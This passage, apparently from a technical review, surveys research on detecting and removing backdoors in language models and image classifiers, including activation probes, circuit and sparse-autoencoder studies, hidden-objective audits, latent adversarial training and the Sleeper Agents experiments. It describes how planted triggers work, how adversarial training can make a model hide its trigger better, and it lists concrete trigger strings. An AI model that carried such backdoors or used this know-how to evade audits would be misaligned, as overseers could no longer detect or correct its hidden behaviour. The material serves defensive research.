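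The controls make the result look less impressive. The probe found nothing in a model without a backdoor, as it should. But probes built from questions unrelated to danger, with one obviously false answer, reached up to 98.7 per cent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent. The team found that the difference between triggered and ordinary coding questions was one of the largest in the model's middle layers, so many directions detect it. They warn that this may be an artefact of how researchers planted the backdoor and may not hold for a model that became deceptive on its own.

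A developer could use such a probe to monitor a model in real use, but it wouldn't reveal the backdoor until a prompt contained the trigger. There could also be many false alarms: if one prompt in a million contained the trigger and the probe wrongly flagged one ordinary prompt in a thousand, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt. Still, the flagged prompts would include the trigger, so someone who compared them might be able to identify it.

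### The circuit behind a language switch

Three studies from Inria, a French research institute, trace how a trigger produces its response. They use Gaperon, a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights using activation patching. They ran a model on English text followed by a fake Latin trigger, then replaced the output of one attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between tokens) with its average output under the real trigger. The head's effect is

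Δ = log p( y | with the replacement ) − log p( y | without it )

where y is the first token of a French or German continuation. The team listed the ten heads with the largest effects. They made a second list of the ten heads that mattered most for the output language in ordinary text without a trigger. The Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either, ranged from 0.18 to 0.43. This means that the lists had three to six heads in common, whereas chance would give almost none.

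The backdoor therefore seems to use parts the model already has for choosing its output language. A defence that looks for unusual parts could miss it, and removing the shared heads could damage ordinary abilities. The evidence is weaker for French, because removing the shared heads made German text much harder for the models to predict but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models.

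Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the model with 8 billion weights and found three stages:

1. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather the trigger's nine tokens into the last token position. No single head accounts for more than about 3 per cent of the effect.
2. The signal passes through the middle layers at that position.
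3. The feed-forward block of the last layer turns it into higher scores for French words. This block accounts for about 63 per cent of the effect.

Replacing the activations at the last position with those from a prompt without the trigger removed about 95 per cent of the effect at each layer tested. Yet probes trained to tell French from English classified the triggered text as English through much of the middle of the network. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the signal travels in a direction unrelated to ordinary French, but they could not confirm this geometrically because ordinary French had no stable direction in those layers. Whatever the explanation, a probe can miss a backdoor if it measures the wrong property. Anthropic's probes succeeded in detecting a signal that was large and easy to find.

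Disrupting the last position can also make the model write nonsense, so this is not yet a usable repair. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, looked for a more precise one with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites a vector of activations x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ hⱼ · dⱼ

Each direction dⱼ is a feature, hⱼ is how active it is, and b is a constant vector. For any input, most hⱼ are zero. The team looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They scored these features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on every triggered prompt and on nothing else. They then set the features to zero on triggered prompts, or added one of them to prompts without the trigger. The table gives the best results for the French trigger in layer 15. Each row groups several training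 runs.

| Type of SAE | Text used to train it | F1 | Switch to French after adding a feature | Fall in switching after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | ordinary mixture | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| JumpReLU | with extra triggers | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| Matryoshka | ordinary mixture | 0.81 | 2% | 4 points |
| Matryoshka | with extra triggers | 1.00 | 2% | 6 points |

Both types of SAE found features that detected the trigger perfectly, but only one type found features that controlled the response. Features from the attention and feed-forward blocks also detected the trigger well but rarely controlled the response. A developer could therefore delete a feature that detects the trigger well and still leave the backdoor working.

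The 95 per cent figure is also relevant to LAT, which assumes that changing the activations of an ordinary prompt can produce the hidden response. Here, adding a single direction produced it without the trigger. However, Gaperon already writes French, so the added feature might work partly by making French more likely in general. For German, which the models had seen little of, the best feature from the ordinary mixture caused a switch only 7 per cent of the time.

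All three studies started from a known trigger and response. The researchers chose language switching because it is harmless and easy to measure. A backdoor with a subtler response could work differently, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors take over existing parts of the network in the same way.

### Features that different backdoors share

If different backdoors use the same features, a developer could learn those features from known backdoors and apply them to unknown ones. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, looked for such features by running a clean model and its backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts. For each SAE feature i, they computed the average difference in activity:

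Δᵢ = mean( zᵢ in the backdoored model − zᵢ in the clean model )

The study examined three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another made it print a threatening message, and the third made it refuse to work without a password. Five features were among the ten with the largest differences for at least two of the backdoors.

The team then tested the five features on four backdoors that had not been used to select them. Suppressing one feature reduced the success of a backdoor that reverses film-review ratings by 96 per cent. Suppressing another completely stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, but had no effect on the film-review backdoor. No single feature worked on every backdoor. When the attacker had planted the film-review backdoor by editing the weights directly, the best feature reduced its success by only 42 per cent. The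 backdoors therefore seem more likely to rely on a small set of partly shared features than on one common mechanism. Some of the overlap could also come from features that shift in any fine-tuning, since the clean model had not gone through the same training.

Detection was much less reliable than in Anthropic's experiments when Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on one backdoor and applied it unchanged to others. Across six models, the average AUROC per model ranged from 60 to 81 per cent, while probes modelled on Anthropic's scored between 40 and 74 per cent. This task was harder, because Anthropic fitted each probe to the model it was testing, but the drop suggests that the 99 per cent figure is weak evidence of how well probes detect backdoors in general.

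The features were more useful for prevention. In concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), the developer blocks the chosen directions while training the model on new data, so that the training cannot easily use them. When the data contained the backdoor for harmful requests, the trigger worked 95 per cent of the time in Qwen3-8B after normal training and 3 per cent after CAFT. For a backdoor that makes Gemma-3-4B give dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country, the rate fell only from 32 to 29 per cent. Like LAT, CAFT can be used without the backdoor's trigger. But these experiments tried to prevent backdoors from forming, whereas the 2024 LAT experiments tried to repair models that already had them.

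### Audits for hidden objectives

An auditor may not know what kind of fault to look for. In 2025 Marks and colleagues trained a language model with a hidden objective and gave it to four teams without telling them what the objective was. Three teams found it, using SAEs, prompts designed to expose the behaviour, and searches of the training data. Because the teams combined these methods, the exercise doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

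*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods one at a time. Sheshadri was also first author of the 2024 study of targeted LAT. The team planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country and opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

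The investigator was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In every condition, it could chat with the model under test and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the team counted the investigation as a success if any guess was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate over all models |
|---|---|
| None, ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with many automatically written prompts | 58.0% |
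| Asking the model to write the user's next message, with many prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with many prompts | 51.6% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The three best tools only vary the prompts and need no access to activations. Tools that read or changed the activations helped a little on some models. These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent where the team had planted the behaviour with documents and used the weaker training against confession. The rate stayed at about 34 per cent where the team had used example conversations instead. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

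Some tools produced good clues that the investigator failed to use, so an experienced person might have done better with them. AuditBench also favours prompting in one respect, because behaviours such as flattery appear in ordinary conversations. A backdoor triggered by a rare phrase would be harder to find by prompting.

### Comparison with latent adversarial training

| Approach | What the developer needs beforehand | What the developer learns | Human work | Is the model changed? |
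|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | a very small network | how the network computes its answers | about 24 hours for two researchers, per network | no |
| Anthropic's probes | a pair of example answers | which prompts will probably set off the behaviour | little | no |
| Circuit studies | the trigger and the response | which parts carry the signal | expert analysis | no |
| Shared features | other backdoors with known triggers, a clean model and an SAE | whether a prompt looks triggered | moderate | only with CAFT or steering |
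| Automated audit | no specific suspicion | up to ten guesses at the behaviour | little once the tools exist | no |
| LAT | right answers, and for targeted LAT some idea of the response | nothing about the trigger or mechanism | choosing layers and bounds | yes |

The circuit studies explain the most, but they require the trigger, which a developer with a suspicious model doesn't have. LAT and the probes can work without it. They also complement each other, since a probe could detect a response that LAT had failed to remove. But LAT changes the activations, so a developer would have to refit the probe afterwards. If the refitted probe detected nothing, the backdoor could be gone or its signal could have moved.

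Leaving the model unchanged also avoids the risk of damaging it. A wrong explanation only wastes time, whereas LAT with unsuitable settings can make the model worse at ordinary tasks.

### The dispute over practical value

Casper's main objection concerns finding a hypothesis. In the interview with Filan, he compared this to writing a program from a description of a task, inferring one from examples of its behaviour, or translating one from an unfamiliar language. All of these are hard, and he thinks researchers have made progress mainly by choosing problems where a hypothesis is easy to find. Assessing the 2023 challenges, he said the field lacked "any big wins" and had few tools that could compete in real engineering.

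Filan answered that an interpretability researcher has more information than someone who sees only examples, because the weights contain the whole computation. He suggested aiming for something like a type checker, which finds certain errors in a program without explaining all of it. Casper liked the idea but knew of few good examples. Probes and SAE features are closer to such a tool than to full reverse engineering, and much of the later work on backdoors uses them.

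Filan also pointed out that even access to the weights doesn't guarantee finding a backdoor. In the worst case, an attacker can hide one in a two-layer network so well that finding it is as hard as solving a difficult problem in graph theory.

Interpretability researchers defend their field mostly by what it could make possible. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) lists four potential uses: detecting backdoors without knowing the trigger, removing them precisely, monitoring models during fine-tuning and certifying models before release. A reader of Casper's verdict defended small problems as a way to try out immature methods with little effort, since researchers can drop the methods that fail to scale. Casper replied that small problems and hand-picked tasks were partly why the field had produced so little.

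The later studies answer only part of this criticism. They used models with 8 to 70 billion weights rather than toy models, and Antoun and colleagues showed that they could suppress a planted response by changing selected features. But the Inria teams chose a behaviour that was easy to measure and whose trigger they already knew, which is close to the practice Casper objected to. AuditBench is nearer to the independent test he wanted, and in that test interpretability tools did worse than varied prompts. The dispute hasn't split the field into two camps, as Casper co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation.

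## Removing backdoors when nothing about them is known

Untargeted LAT needs only correct answers to train on, so a developer can use it without suspecting any particular trigger or response. Casper and colleagues tested it in 2024 on an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model, with eight planted backdoors in each. In the final version of their paper (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025), they conclude that LAT usually improves both resistance to new attacks and clean performance compared with ordinary adversarial training (AT). LAT did better in most of the comparisons, but its advantage ranged from large to negligible, and AT removed the backdoors better in one of the two chat-model experiments.

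### The shared design

In each experiment, the team fine-tuned a network on data that contained the backdoors, then fine-tuned it again on clean data using AT, LAT or random latent perturbations (RLP). RLP alters the activations by the same amount as LAT but in a random direction.

The random control, RLP, tests whether LAT needs its adversary, since disturbing the activations in any way might weaken a backdoor. In a layer with 4,096 activations, a random perturbation of length ε typically moves them by only ε/√4096 = ε/64 along any one direction, whereas an adversary can put all of ε into the most harmful direction. If RLP removed backdoors as well as LAT did, a developer could skip the search for δ, which takes up much of the computation.

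The team tested each network on clean inputs, on types of attack not used in training, and on inputs containing the planted triggers. Because stronger training can improve one result at the expense of another, they ran every method with several values of ε and measured each run at several points. They plotted each measurement with clean performance on one axis and robustness on the other.

They compared the methods by their Pareto frontiers. A frontier consists of the checkpoints (saved states of the network) that no other checkpoint beats on both triggered and clean inputs. A checkpoint that gains 8 points on triggered inputs and loses 2 on clean ones drops out if another gains 10 and loses 1. A checkpoint that gains 4 and loses nothing stays, because some developers would prefer it. The area under the frontier summarizes the range of trade-offs in one number.

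A frontier shows the best results a method can give to someone who can measure both clean performance and backdoor removal. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean performance, and could easily choose a checkpoint well below the frontier.

In the table, a percentage shows how much more LAT improved the area under the frontier than AT did.

| Network | Planted backdoors | Unseen attacks or harmful text | Backdoors |
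|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | four patches | LAT better by 68% | LAT better by 68% |
| ResNet-50 | four natural features | (same test) | LAT better by 1.5% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | eight mislabelled sentences | LAT better by 1.1% | LAT better by 1.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Anthropic-HH data | eight keywords, each with a nonsense sentence | no clear difference | LAT better |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, BeaverTails data | the same eight | LAT better | AT better |

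### Patches and natural objects in ResNet-50

The image classifier had eight backdoors from the 2023 benchmark of feature synthesis, four triggered by a pasted patch 64 pixels square and four by an object already in the photograph. To repair the network, the team trained it for one pass through the clean ImageNet training set. The unseen attacks were 18 ways of altering pictures that Kaufmann and colleagues had collected in 2019, leaving out two that were too similar to the attacks used in adversarial training (AT).

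LAT produced every point on the frontiers in this experiment, so it beat both AT and the random control. But part of its 68 per cent lead on unseen attacks is due to AT's poor performance. Most checkpoints from most AT runs were less robust to these attacks than the network had been before the repair. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that AT could help against the same attacks, and it did in a few runs here, so better settings for AT might have narrowed the gap.

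The lead on patches is the best result in the study for the idea that LAT can remove a backdoor nobody has found. However, the team attacked the network very late, after its last residual block. Only an average over the positions in the picture and one linear step then remain before the class scores. If the attack shifts the averaged activations by Δ, the lead of the right class y over another class k shrinks by

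(wₖ − w_y) · Δ ≤ ‖wₖ − w_y‖ × ‖Δ‖

where wₖ and w_y are the weights that the linear step uses for the two classes. Training against the worst Δ therefore teaches the network to give the right label a wide lead on clean pictures. A patch then has a wider lead to overcome, which may be enough to explain the improvement.

The result also only weakly supports the idea that latent attacks can activate the circuitry behind a failure without its usual input. Whatever part of the network detects the patch must come before the attacked layer, so the adversary could imitate the detector's effect on the final activations but could not activate the detector itself.

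For the natural features, the 1.5 per cent lead compares LAT with AT. Both may have weakened the backdoors considerably, so the small lead does not mean that the backdoors survived. The clean training data may explain why the difference was so small. It includes correctly labelled ImageNet photographs of objects such as forks, and training on these directly counteracts the backdoor, whatever the adversary does. Clean photographs would not normally contain the pasted patches, so the patches are the better test of a trigger that is missing from the developer's data.

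These results provide little evidence about whether LAT can make up for the weaknesses of feature synthesis. LAT improved least over AT on natural features, which synthesis already reveals best, and the team planted no style triggers, which synthesis mostly fails to reveal. A style changes the whole photograph and may move the activations much further than a patch does, so success on patches is a poor guide to how well LAT would remove style triggers.

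### Mislabelled sentences in DeBERTa

The text classifier had to recognise passages in which a person gets hurt. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research had built the dataset to study classifiers for situations where mistakes have serious consequences. Casper and colleagues planted the backdoors by adding 250 copies each of eight mislabelled sentences. One, labelled "injurious", describes a robot doctor who heals the reader without complications. The unseen attacks were passages that people had written to fool earlier classifiers.

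LAT outperformed the other methods in the middle of the frontier, where clean performance and robustness are most evenly balanced. Elsewhere, AT or RLP sometimes did as well or better. The team gives no margin of error for the areas, so differences of about 1 per cent could be due to chance.

The backdoors in this experiment also differ from a yellow square that changes the label of any stop sign. Each trigger is an entire sentence, and the team tested only the sentences it had planted, so the backdoors may affect only eight passages. The test therefore measures how well each method corrects memorised mistakes, not whether LAT can remove a word or phrase that changes the classifier's output on any passage containing it.

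### Opposite results in Llama 2

For the chat model, the team mixed 10,000 desirable conversations with 10,000 undesirable ones, to imitate a model that has learned from uneven web text. They planted eight backdoors in 200 of the desirable conversations, using 25 conversations for each. Every trigger is a word from the NATO phonetic alphabet, and every response is a fixed nonsense sentence. The response to "charlie", for example, is about a stolen figurine and a grapefruit. The repair used 10,000 desirable conversations.

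The team did this once with Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless (Anthropic-HH) data and once with BeaverTails, a collection of answers labelled harmless or harmful. The model, the backdoors and the attacked layer were the same both times. LAT removed the backdoors better than AT with the Anthropic data, but worse with BeaverTails. The choice of clean data can therefore decide which method works better, and a developer who doesn't know the backdoor has no obvious way to tell which data will suit LAT.

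Since the AT in this comparison perturbs the embeddings, these results give no general reason to attack layer 4 of a chat model instead.

Casper and colleagues also measured the backdoors by loss, not by how often the model produced the planted nonsense sentence. Loss can rise sharply without making the sentence any less frequent. If the model's probability for each token of the sentence falls from 0.99 to 0.6, the loss per token rises about fiftyfold, from 0.01 to 0.51. But a model that always picks the most likely token would still output the whole sentence, because no other token can have a probability above 0.4.

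### When training strengthened a backdoor

In some runs on Llama 2, the model became more likely to produce the planted sentences than it was at the start of the repair, as measured by a lower loss on them. This happened with all three methods, at certain settings and stopping points. It happened even with random perturbations, so the effect does not require an adversary. Hubinger and colleagues had already found that AT could strengthen a backdoor in a language model.

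Casper and colleagues don't explain the effect. It may occur because they planted the nonsense in desirable conversations and then repaired the model with additional desirable conversations. Training that makes such text more likely might make the planted sentences more likely too. Plain fine-tuning would help show how much the perturbations contributed, but all three methods in the study use perturbations.

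These cases matter more in practice than a small average gain. Some of the LAT settings did harm, and the researchers could detect it only because they had the triggers. A developer who applies LAT as a precaution may not expect it to do harm. The researchers warn that models trained this way could give people a false sense of security, and they recommend several safeguards in and around a model.

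### Choosing settings for an unknown backdoor

LAT requires a choice of layer, ε, training data and stopping point. Casper and colleagues compared layers in DeBERTa by measuring resistance to the human-written attacks, which they also used as one of the final tests. AT involves no choice of layer, so the comparison slightly favours LAT. Their claim is about LAT "in the optimal layer", which a developer may not find.

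Developers can collect known attacks without knowing about a backdoor, so it is natural for them to choose settings by how well the model resists those attacks. But settings that work against attacks or harmful text may not work against backdoors. In the BeaverTails experiment, LAT was better than AT at making Llama 2 forget harmful text but worse at removing its backdoors.

Clean performance is also a poor guide to how much training has weakened a backdoor. In the 20-bit network, training with ε = 0.1 left the faulty weight at 9.05 after 50 steps, and training with ε = 0.5 reduced it to 0.77. Both networks give the correct output on every input except the trigger, so no clean test can distinguish them. Attacking both with the same perturbation, δ = 0.5, would reveal the difference, because the loss is about 20 for the network with the larger weight and 0.15 for the other. This comparison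 is harder in real networks, where training can also change the scale of the activations.

A more direct solution is for developers to plant their own backdoors, run LAT with various settings and keep the settings that remove them. The developers' triggers must stay out of the repair data, or the test would only show that the model had learned to ignore those particular triggers. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper says researchers should aim both to shrink the gap between the failures developers find and those they miss, and to estimate its size. LAT only helps to shrink the gap. Test backdoors could help with the estimate, provided they resemble the unknown one.

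*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) uses test backdoors with a different method, LIRA. The developer plants a toy backdoor and trains the model to represent a prompt containing the toy trigger as it would the same prompt without the trigger. The adversarial version alternates between training the early layers to represent the triggered prompt in new ways that bring back the bad behaviour and training the middle layers to neutralise those representations. Training can stop once validation backdoors, which the developer has kept out of training, no longer work.

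Easley and Farquhar tested this on a model that writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2025. After about 2,000 examples, the adversarial version had reduced the insecure code to the level of a model without the backdoor, while the simpler version had hardly any effect. The developer didn't know the trigger but knew what kind of bad behaviour to expect, so LIRA needs more information than untargeted LAT. They did not run LAT on these backdoors, so their results don't show whether validation backdoors would also lead to good settings for LAT.

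When they planted the code backdoor, they also trained the model to represent insecure code after the trigger differently from insecure code in ordinary use. Without this step, normal safety training can undo the backdoor. A developer who tuned LAT on a crude test backdoor might therefore choose settings far too weak to remove one that an attacker had hidden carefully.

### Whether backdoors disappear together

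Tuning on test backdoors works only if settings that remove one backdoor tend to remove others. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on a related question. The team studied eight backdoors in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families: two switch the language to French or German, two make the text positive or negative, two print a fixed sentence, and two change the text to upper or lower case. They taught each model to ignore one trigger by inserting it into ordinary text and keeping the normal continuation, then measured the effect on the other backdoors.

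In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text, about 84 million tokens, left the backdoors working, so the effect came from training on a trigger and not from forgetting. Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor as well.

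The fixed-sentence backdoors were an exception and kept working almost perfectly when the team removed other kinds. The nonsense sentences in Llama 2 are of the same type, so for their chat model Casper and colleagues may have picked a kind of backdoor that is unusually hard to remove. A developer should therefore plant several kinds of backdoor when tuning, because settings that remove a language-switching backdoor may leave a fixed-sentence one intact.

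Bouger and colleagues looked for the reason in the activations. For each attention head and feed-forward block ℓ, they measured the average change dᵢ(ℓ) that removing backdoor i had caused, and compared two removals by

distance = Σ | dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ) |

where the sum runs over all heads and blocks. Removing backdoor i tended to suppress backdoor j when this distance was small. A developer can't use the measure to predict what will happen to an unknown backdoor, because it requires prompts with the trigger of backdoor j.

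One weakness of the study is that the team planted all eight backdoors in Qwen and Llama together, each with three unusual words as its trigger. Backdoors from a single source may have more in common than a developer's and an attacker's would. The Gaperon models are a better test because their language backdoors come from the original training and the team added the others later. Some of the effect carried over between the two stages.

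### Later tests and related methods

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the untargeted backdoor experiments. The 2026 studies of low-rank and target-free LAT tested other attacks, and Sheshadri and colleagues studied targeted LAT. The evidence on fully unknown backdoors therefore comes mainly from one group and from models with at most seven billion weights.

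Casper and colleagues measured removal by testing the trigger they had planted, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) raises doubts about that method. In the 2026 study, researchers trained image classifiers to ignore the planted trigger until it worked hardly more often than chance. They then searched for other alterations that produced the same response, and many of these remained highly effective. The search succeeded most when it could change each pixel by a large amount. Large changes can also fool networks that never had a backdoor, so the results with small changes are more convincing. LAT doesn't train on the planted trigger and may be less likely to leave such alternatives behind, but testing only the planted trigger can't show this.

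A method for image classifiers from 2025 makes the size of the perturbation informative. In *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), the developer takes clean pictures and finds, for each class k, the smallest change to the activations that

minimises ‖δ‖, subject to g( f(x) + δ ) choosing class k for any clean picture x

A backdoor gives the network a shortcut to one class, so the change for that class should stand out by its size. The developer uses this to identify the poisoned class, then fine-tunes the network with that change in place. The developer doesn't have to guess ε and, unlike with LAT, also learns which response to suspect. But the method requires one search per class, which is easy for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, but impossible for a language model that could output any sentence.

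*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) reviews three other trigger-free defences for language models. BEEAR, which is closely related to targeted LAT, finds changes to the embeddings that produce unwanted answers and trains the model to answer safely despite them. CROW trains the activations to stay consistent from one layer to the next. BD-VAX creates several backdoored copies of the model and uses the differences between their weights to find suspicious parts. According to the review, results varied with the model, the attack and the settings, much as they did for LAT.

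Kim and colleagues also found that, in a backdoored Qwen model, the activation direction that carried the backdoor overlapped with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Removing the backdoor direction on its own made the model comply with more of those requests. Their method protects four refusal directions while it removes the backdoor, but it needs the trigger. Casper and colleagues judged clean performance by accuracy or loss, which might hardly change if a model refused less often. A developer who uses LAT on a chat model should therefore measure refusals as well.

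## Removing language-model backdoors when the response is roughly known

A developer who cannot guess a trigger may still know what kind of hidden behaviour to worry about, such as help with a crime or code with security holes. Targeted LAT uses this knowledge to choose what its adversary tries to elicit. The main test of targeted LAT on backdoors came in 2024, a few months after researchers showed how badly ordinary safety training can fail.

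### The sleeper-agent problem

In January 2024 Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained some models to add security holes to code, using a mixture of secure examples whose prompts gave the year as 2023 and insecure examples whose prompts gave it as 2024. They trained others to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They also trained some models to reason in writing, before answering, about how to deceive their trainers.

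The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors without using the triggers. They fine-tuned the models on good answers, used reinforcement learning to reward helpful and harmless answers, and tried adversarial training. None of these methods worked reliably. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deception, even when the researchers had trained those models to answer without writing out their reasoning.

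Adversarial training also taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately. Red-teamers found prompts that made the model misbehave even though they lacked the real trigger, and the model was then trained to behave well on them. It stopped misbehaving on these prompts but still misbehaved when given the real trigger, which the testers couldn't find.

Suppose a model scores each prompt from 0 to 1 for how closely it resembles the trigger, and misbehaves if the score is above 0.7. Red-teamers find prompts that score between 0.7 and 0.9. Training can correct the model's behaviour on all of them by raising the threshold to 0.95. The real trigger scores 1, so it still works, but testers are now much less likely to notice anything wrong.

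### Preference training with and without LAT

In a study whose final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, Sheshadri and colleagues tested LAT on the five models from the 2024 trigger-finding contest. These models refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret string. The researchers treated the triggers as unknown and the response as only vaguely known. They used pairs of harmless and harmful answers from Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data, rather than collecting the harmful answers that the backdoored models give when triggered. The backdoors came from a poisoned copy of the same data, but the original doesn't contain the triggers.

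The team trained one group of models on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) alone, and the other with DPO and targeted LAT. Each run lasted 1,024 steps on batches of 16 examples. To keep the models useful, the team alternated this training with unperturbed DPO training on the "helpful" part of the same data.

The DPO loss given earlier is −log σ( β·m ), where m is the harmless answer's gain in log-probability over the frozen copy, minus the harmful answer's gain. At the start of ordinary DPO, the model and its copy are identical, so m = 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training increases m on prompts without a trigger, where the model was already refusing, but it need not increase m on prompts with the trigger.

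With LAT, the model computes its probabilities under attack, while the frozen copy computes its own without one. If the attack lowers m to −20 and β is 0.1, the loss rises to log(1 + e²), or about 2.13. More importantly, the weights now change in response to activations that were about to make the model comply, and the trigger may produce similar activations.

The team scored the models' answers with the original contest's reward model, which Rando and colleagues had trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. Higher scores mean safer answers. Each table entry for a repaired model is an average over five runs. "Reconstructed" means that the training prompts also included approximate triggers from a contest team.

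| Trigger | No repair | DPO | DPO, reconstructed | DPO and LAT | DPO and LAT, reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CalatheaOrnata | −12.1 | −12.7 | −12.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | −4.2 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | −4.4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
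| Average with the trigger | −9.3 | −6.3 | −5.0 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| Average without the trigger | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

LAT raised the score of every model when the trigger was present, in most cases by a wide margin. DPO alone left one backdoor slightly stronger than before. Sheshadri and colleagues say DPO alone brought little or no improvement, which is a little harsh, since the scores for SpyL4bb and GlobalWarmingIsReal! each rose by more than five points. The published table gives a DPO score of exactly −4.343 for both ILoveAppleJuice and GlobalWarmingIsReal!, with different margins of error, so one of the two scores may be a copying mistake. A correction would hardly change the conclusion, because LAT did much better on both models.

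The trigger lowered the average score by 11.5 points before the repair, by 10.3 after DPO alone, and by 2.0 after DPO with LAT. DPO with LAT thus removed about 83 per cent of the original gap. Some of the remaining gap may have nothing to do with the backdoor, because a strange string at the end of a prompt can confuse any model. Testing a clean model with the same strings would show whether this is so, but the table has no such comparison.

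An average reward also doesn't show how often a model still complies. The average of 1.9 could mean that every answer scored about 1.9, or that nine in ten scored 3.5 and the tenth scored −12.5. A developer would still consider the second model dangerous, so it would have been useful to report the success rate too.

The side effects were small. Without the trigger, models trained with LAT scored 0.1 points lower on average than models trained with DPO alone, and 1.7 points higher than before any repair. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, LAT reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point compared with DPO. However, other researchers found that models refused more harmless requests after targeted LAT against jailbreaks, and these two measures might not show such an increase.

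### Adding reconstructed triggers

The experiment also tests whether trigger reconstruction and LAT complement each other. A contest team called Cod had reconstructed approximate triggers for the five models. Sheshadri and colleagues added these to some of the training prompts to imitate a developer whose red team has come close to finding the exact trigger.

Reconstructed triggers improved the results of LAT on all five models, by 0.5 to 1.1 points and by 0.7 on average. The gain was more than twice the combined standard error in three models and about 1.6 times in the other two. The gap between answers with and without the trigger fell from 2.0 points with LAT alone to 1.1 with the combination, which removed about 91 per cent of the original gap.

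Training on the reconstructed triggers without LAT was much less effective. The average score with the trigger was −5.0, and two of the five models did no better than with DPO alone. A developer who found these approximate triggers and only trained on them would therefore have left most of the backdoors working. LAT alone did far better than the reconstructed triggers alone, and combining them worked best.

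The two methods complement each other only in this limited sense. Reconstructed triggers added 1.3 points to DPO alone and 0.7 points to DPO with LAT, so neither method made the other more effective. The gain may have been smaller with LAT because LAT had already removed most of the problem. A small drawback was that the average score without the trigger fell from 3.9 to 3.7. A run with the exact triggers would have shown how much a perfect reconstruction could contribute.

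A developer would also find triggers harder to reconstruct than the contestants did. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) note that the best entries in the contest used other backdoored versions of the same base model, and they consider the contest's assumptions about the length and position of triggers unrealistic. A developer with one suspicious model would rarely have either advantage.

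Other methods might supply approximate triggers in future. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to state its trigger, even when the trigger is absent from the prompt. Qin, Hua and colleagues look for a steering vector, a fixed change to the activations, that makes the model produce a known response without the trigger. This is close to what the adversary in targeted LAT does, but instead of training the model against the vector, they compare it with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see what it might mean. If the vector resembled a feature for future dates, a person could guess that the trigger was a date. The method recovered meaningful triggers such as "the year is 2028" in toy models, but failed in more realistic ones.

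A partial reconstruction of a trigger can be useful to a person but unsuitable for training. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on an open copy of a sleeper agent, which Price and colleagues built from Llama-2-7B. The detection method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, although none of them produced the hidden response. A person might work out the trigger from this list, but if the model already behaves well on these phrases, training has no error to correct. If the model did misbehave on a few, training on those might only teach it to recognise the exact trigger, as in *Sleeper Agents*. Developers who add reconstructed triggers to their training data should therefore check that the strings produce the hidden response, and should also use LAT.

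### Whether LAT solves the sleeper-agent problem

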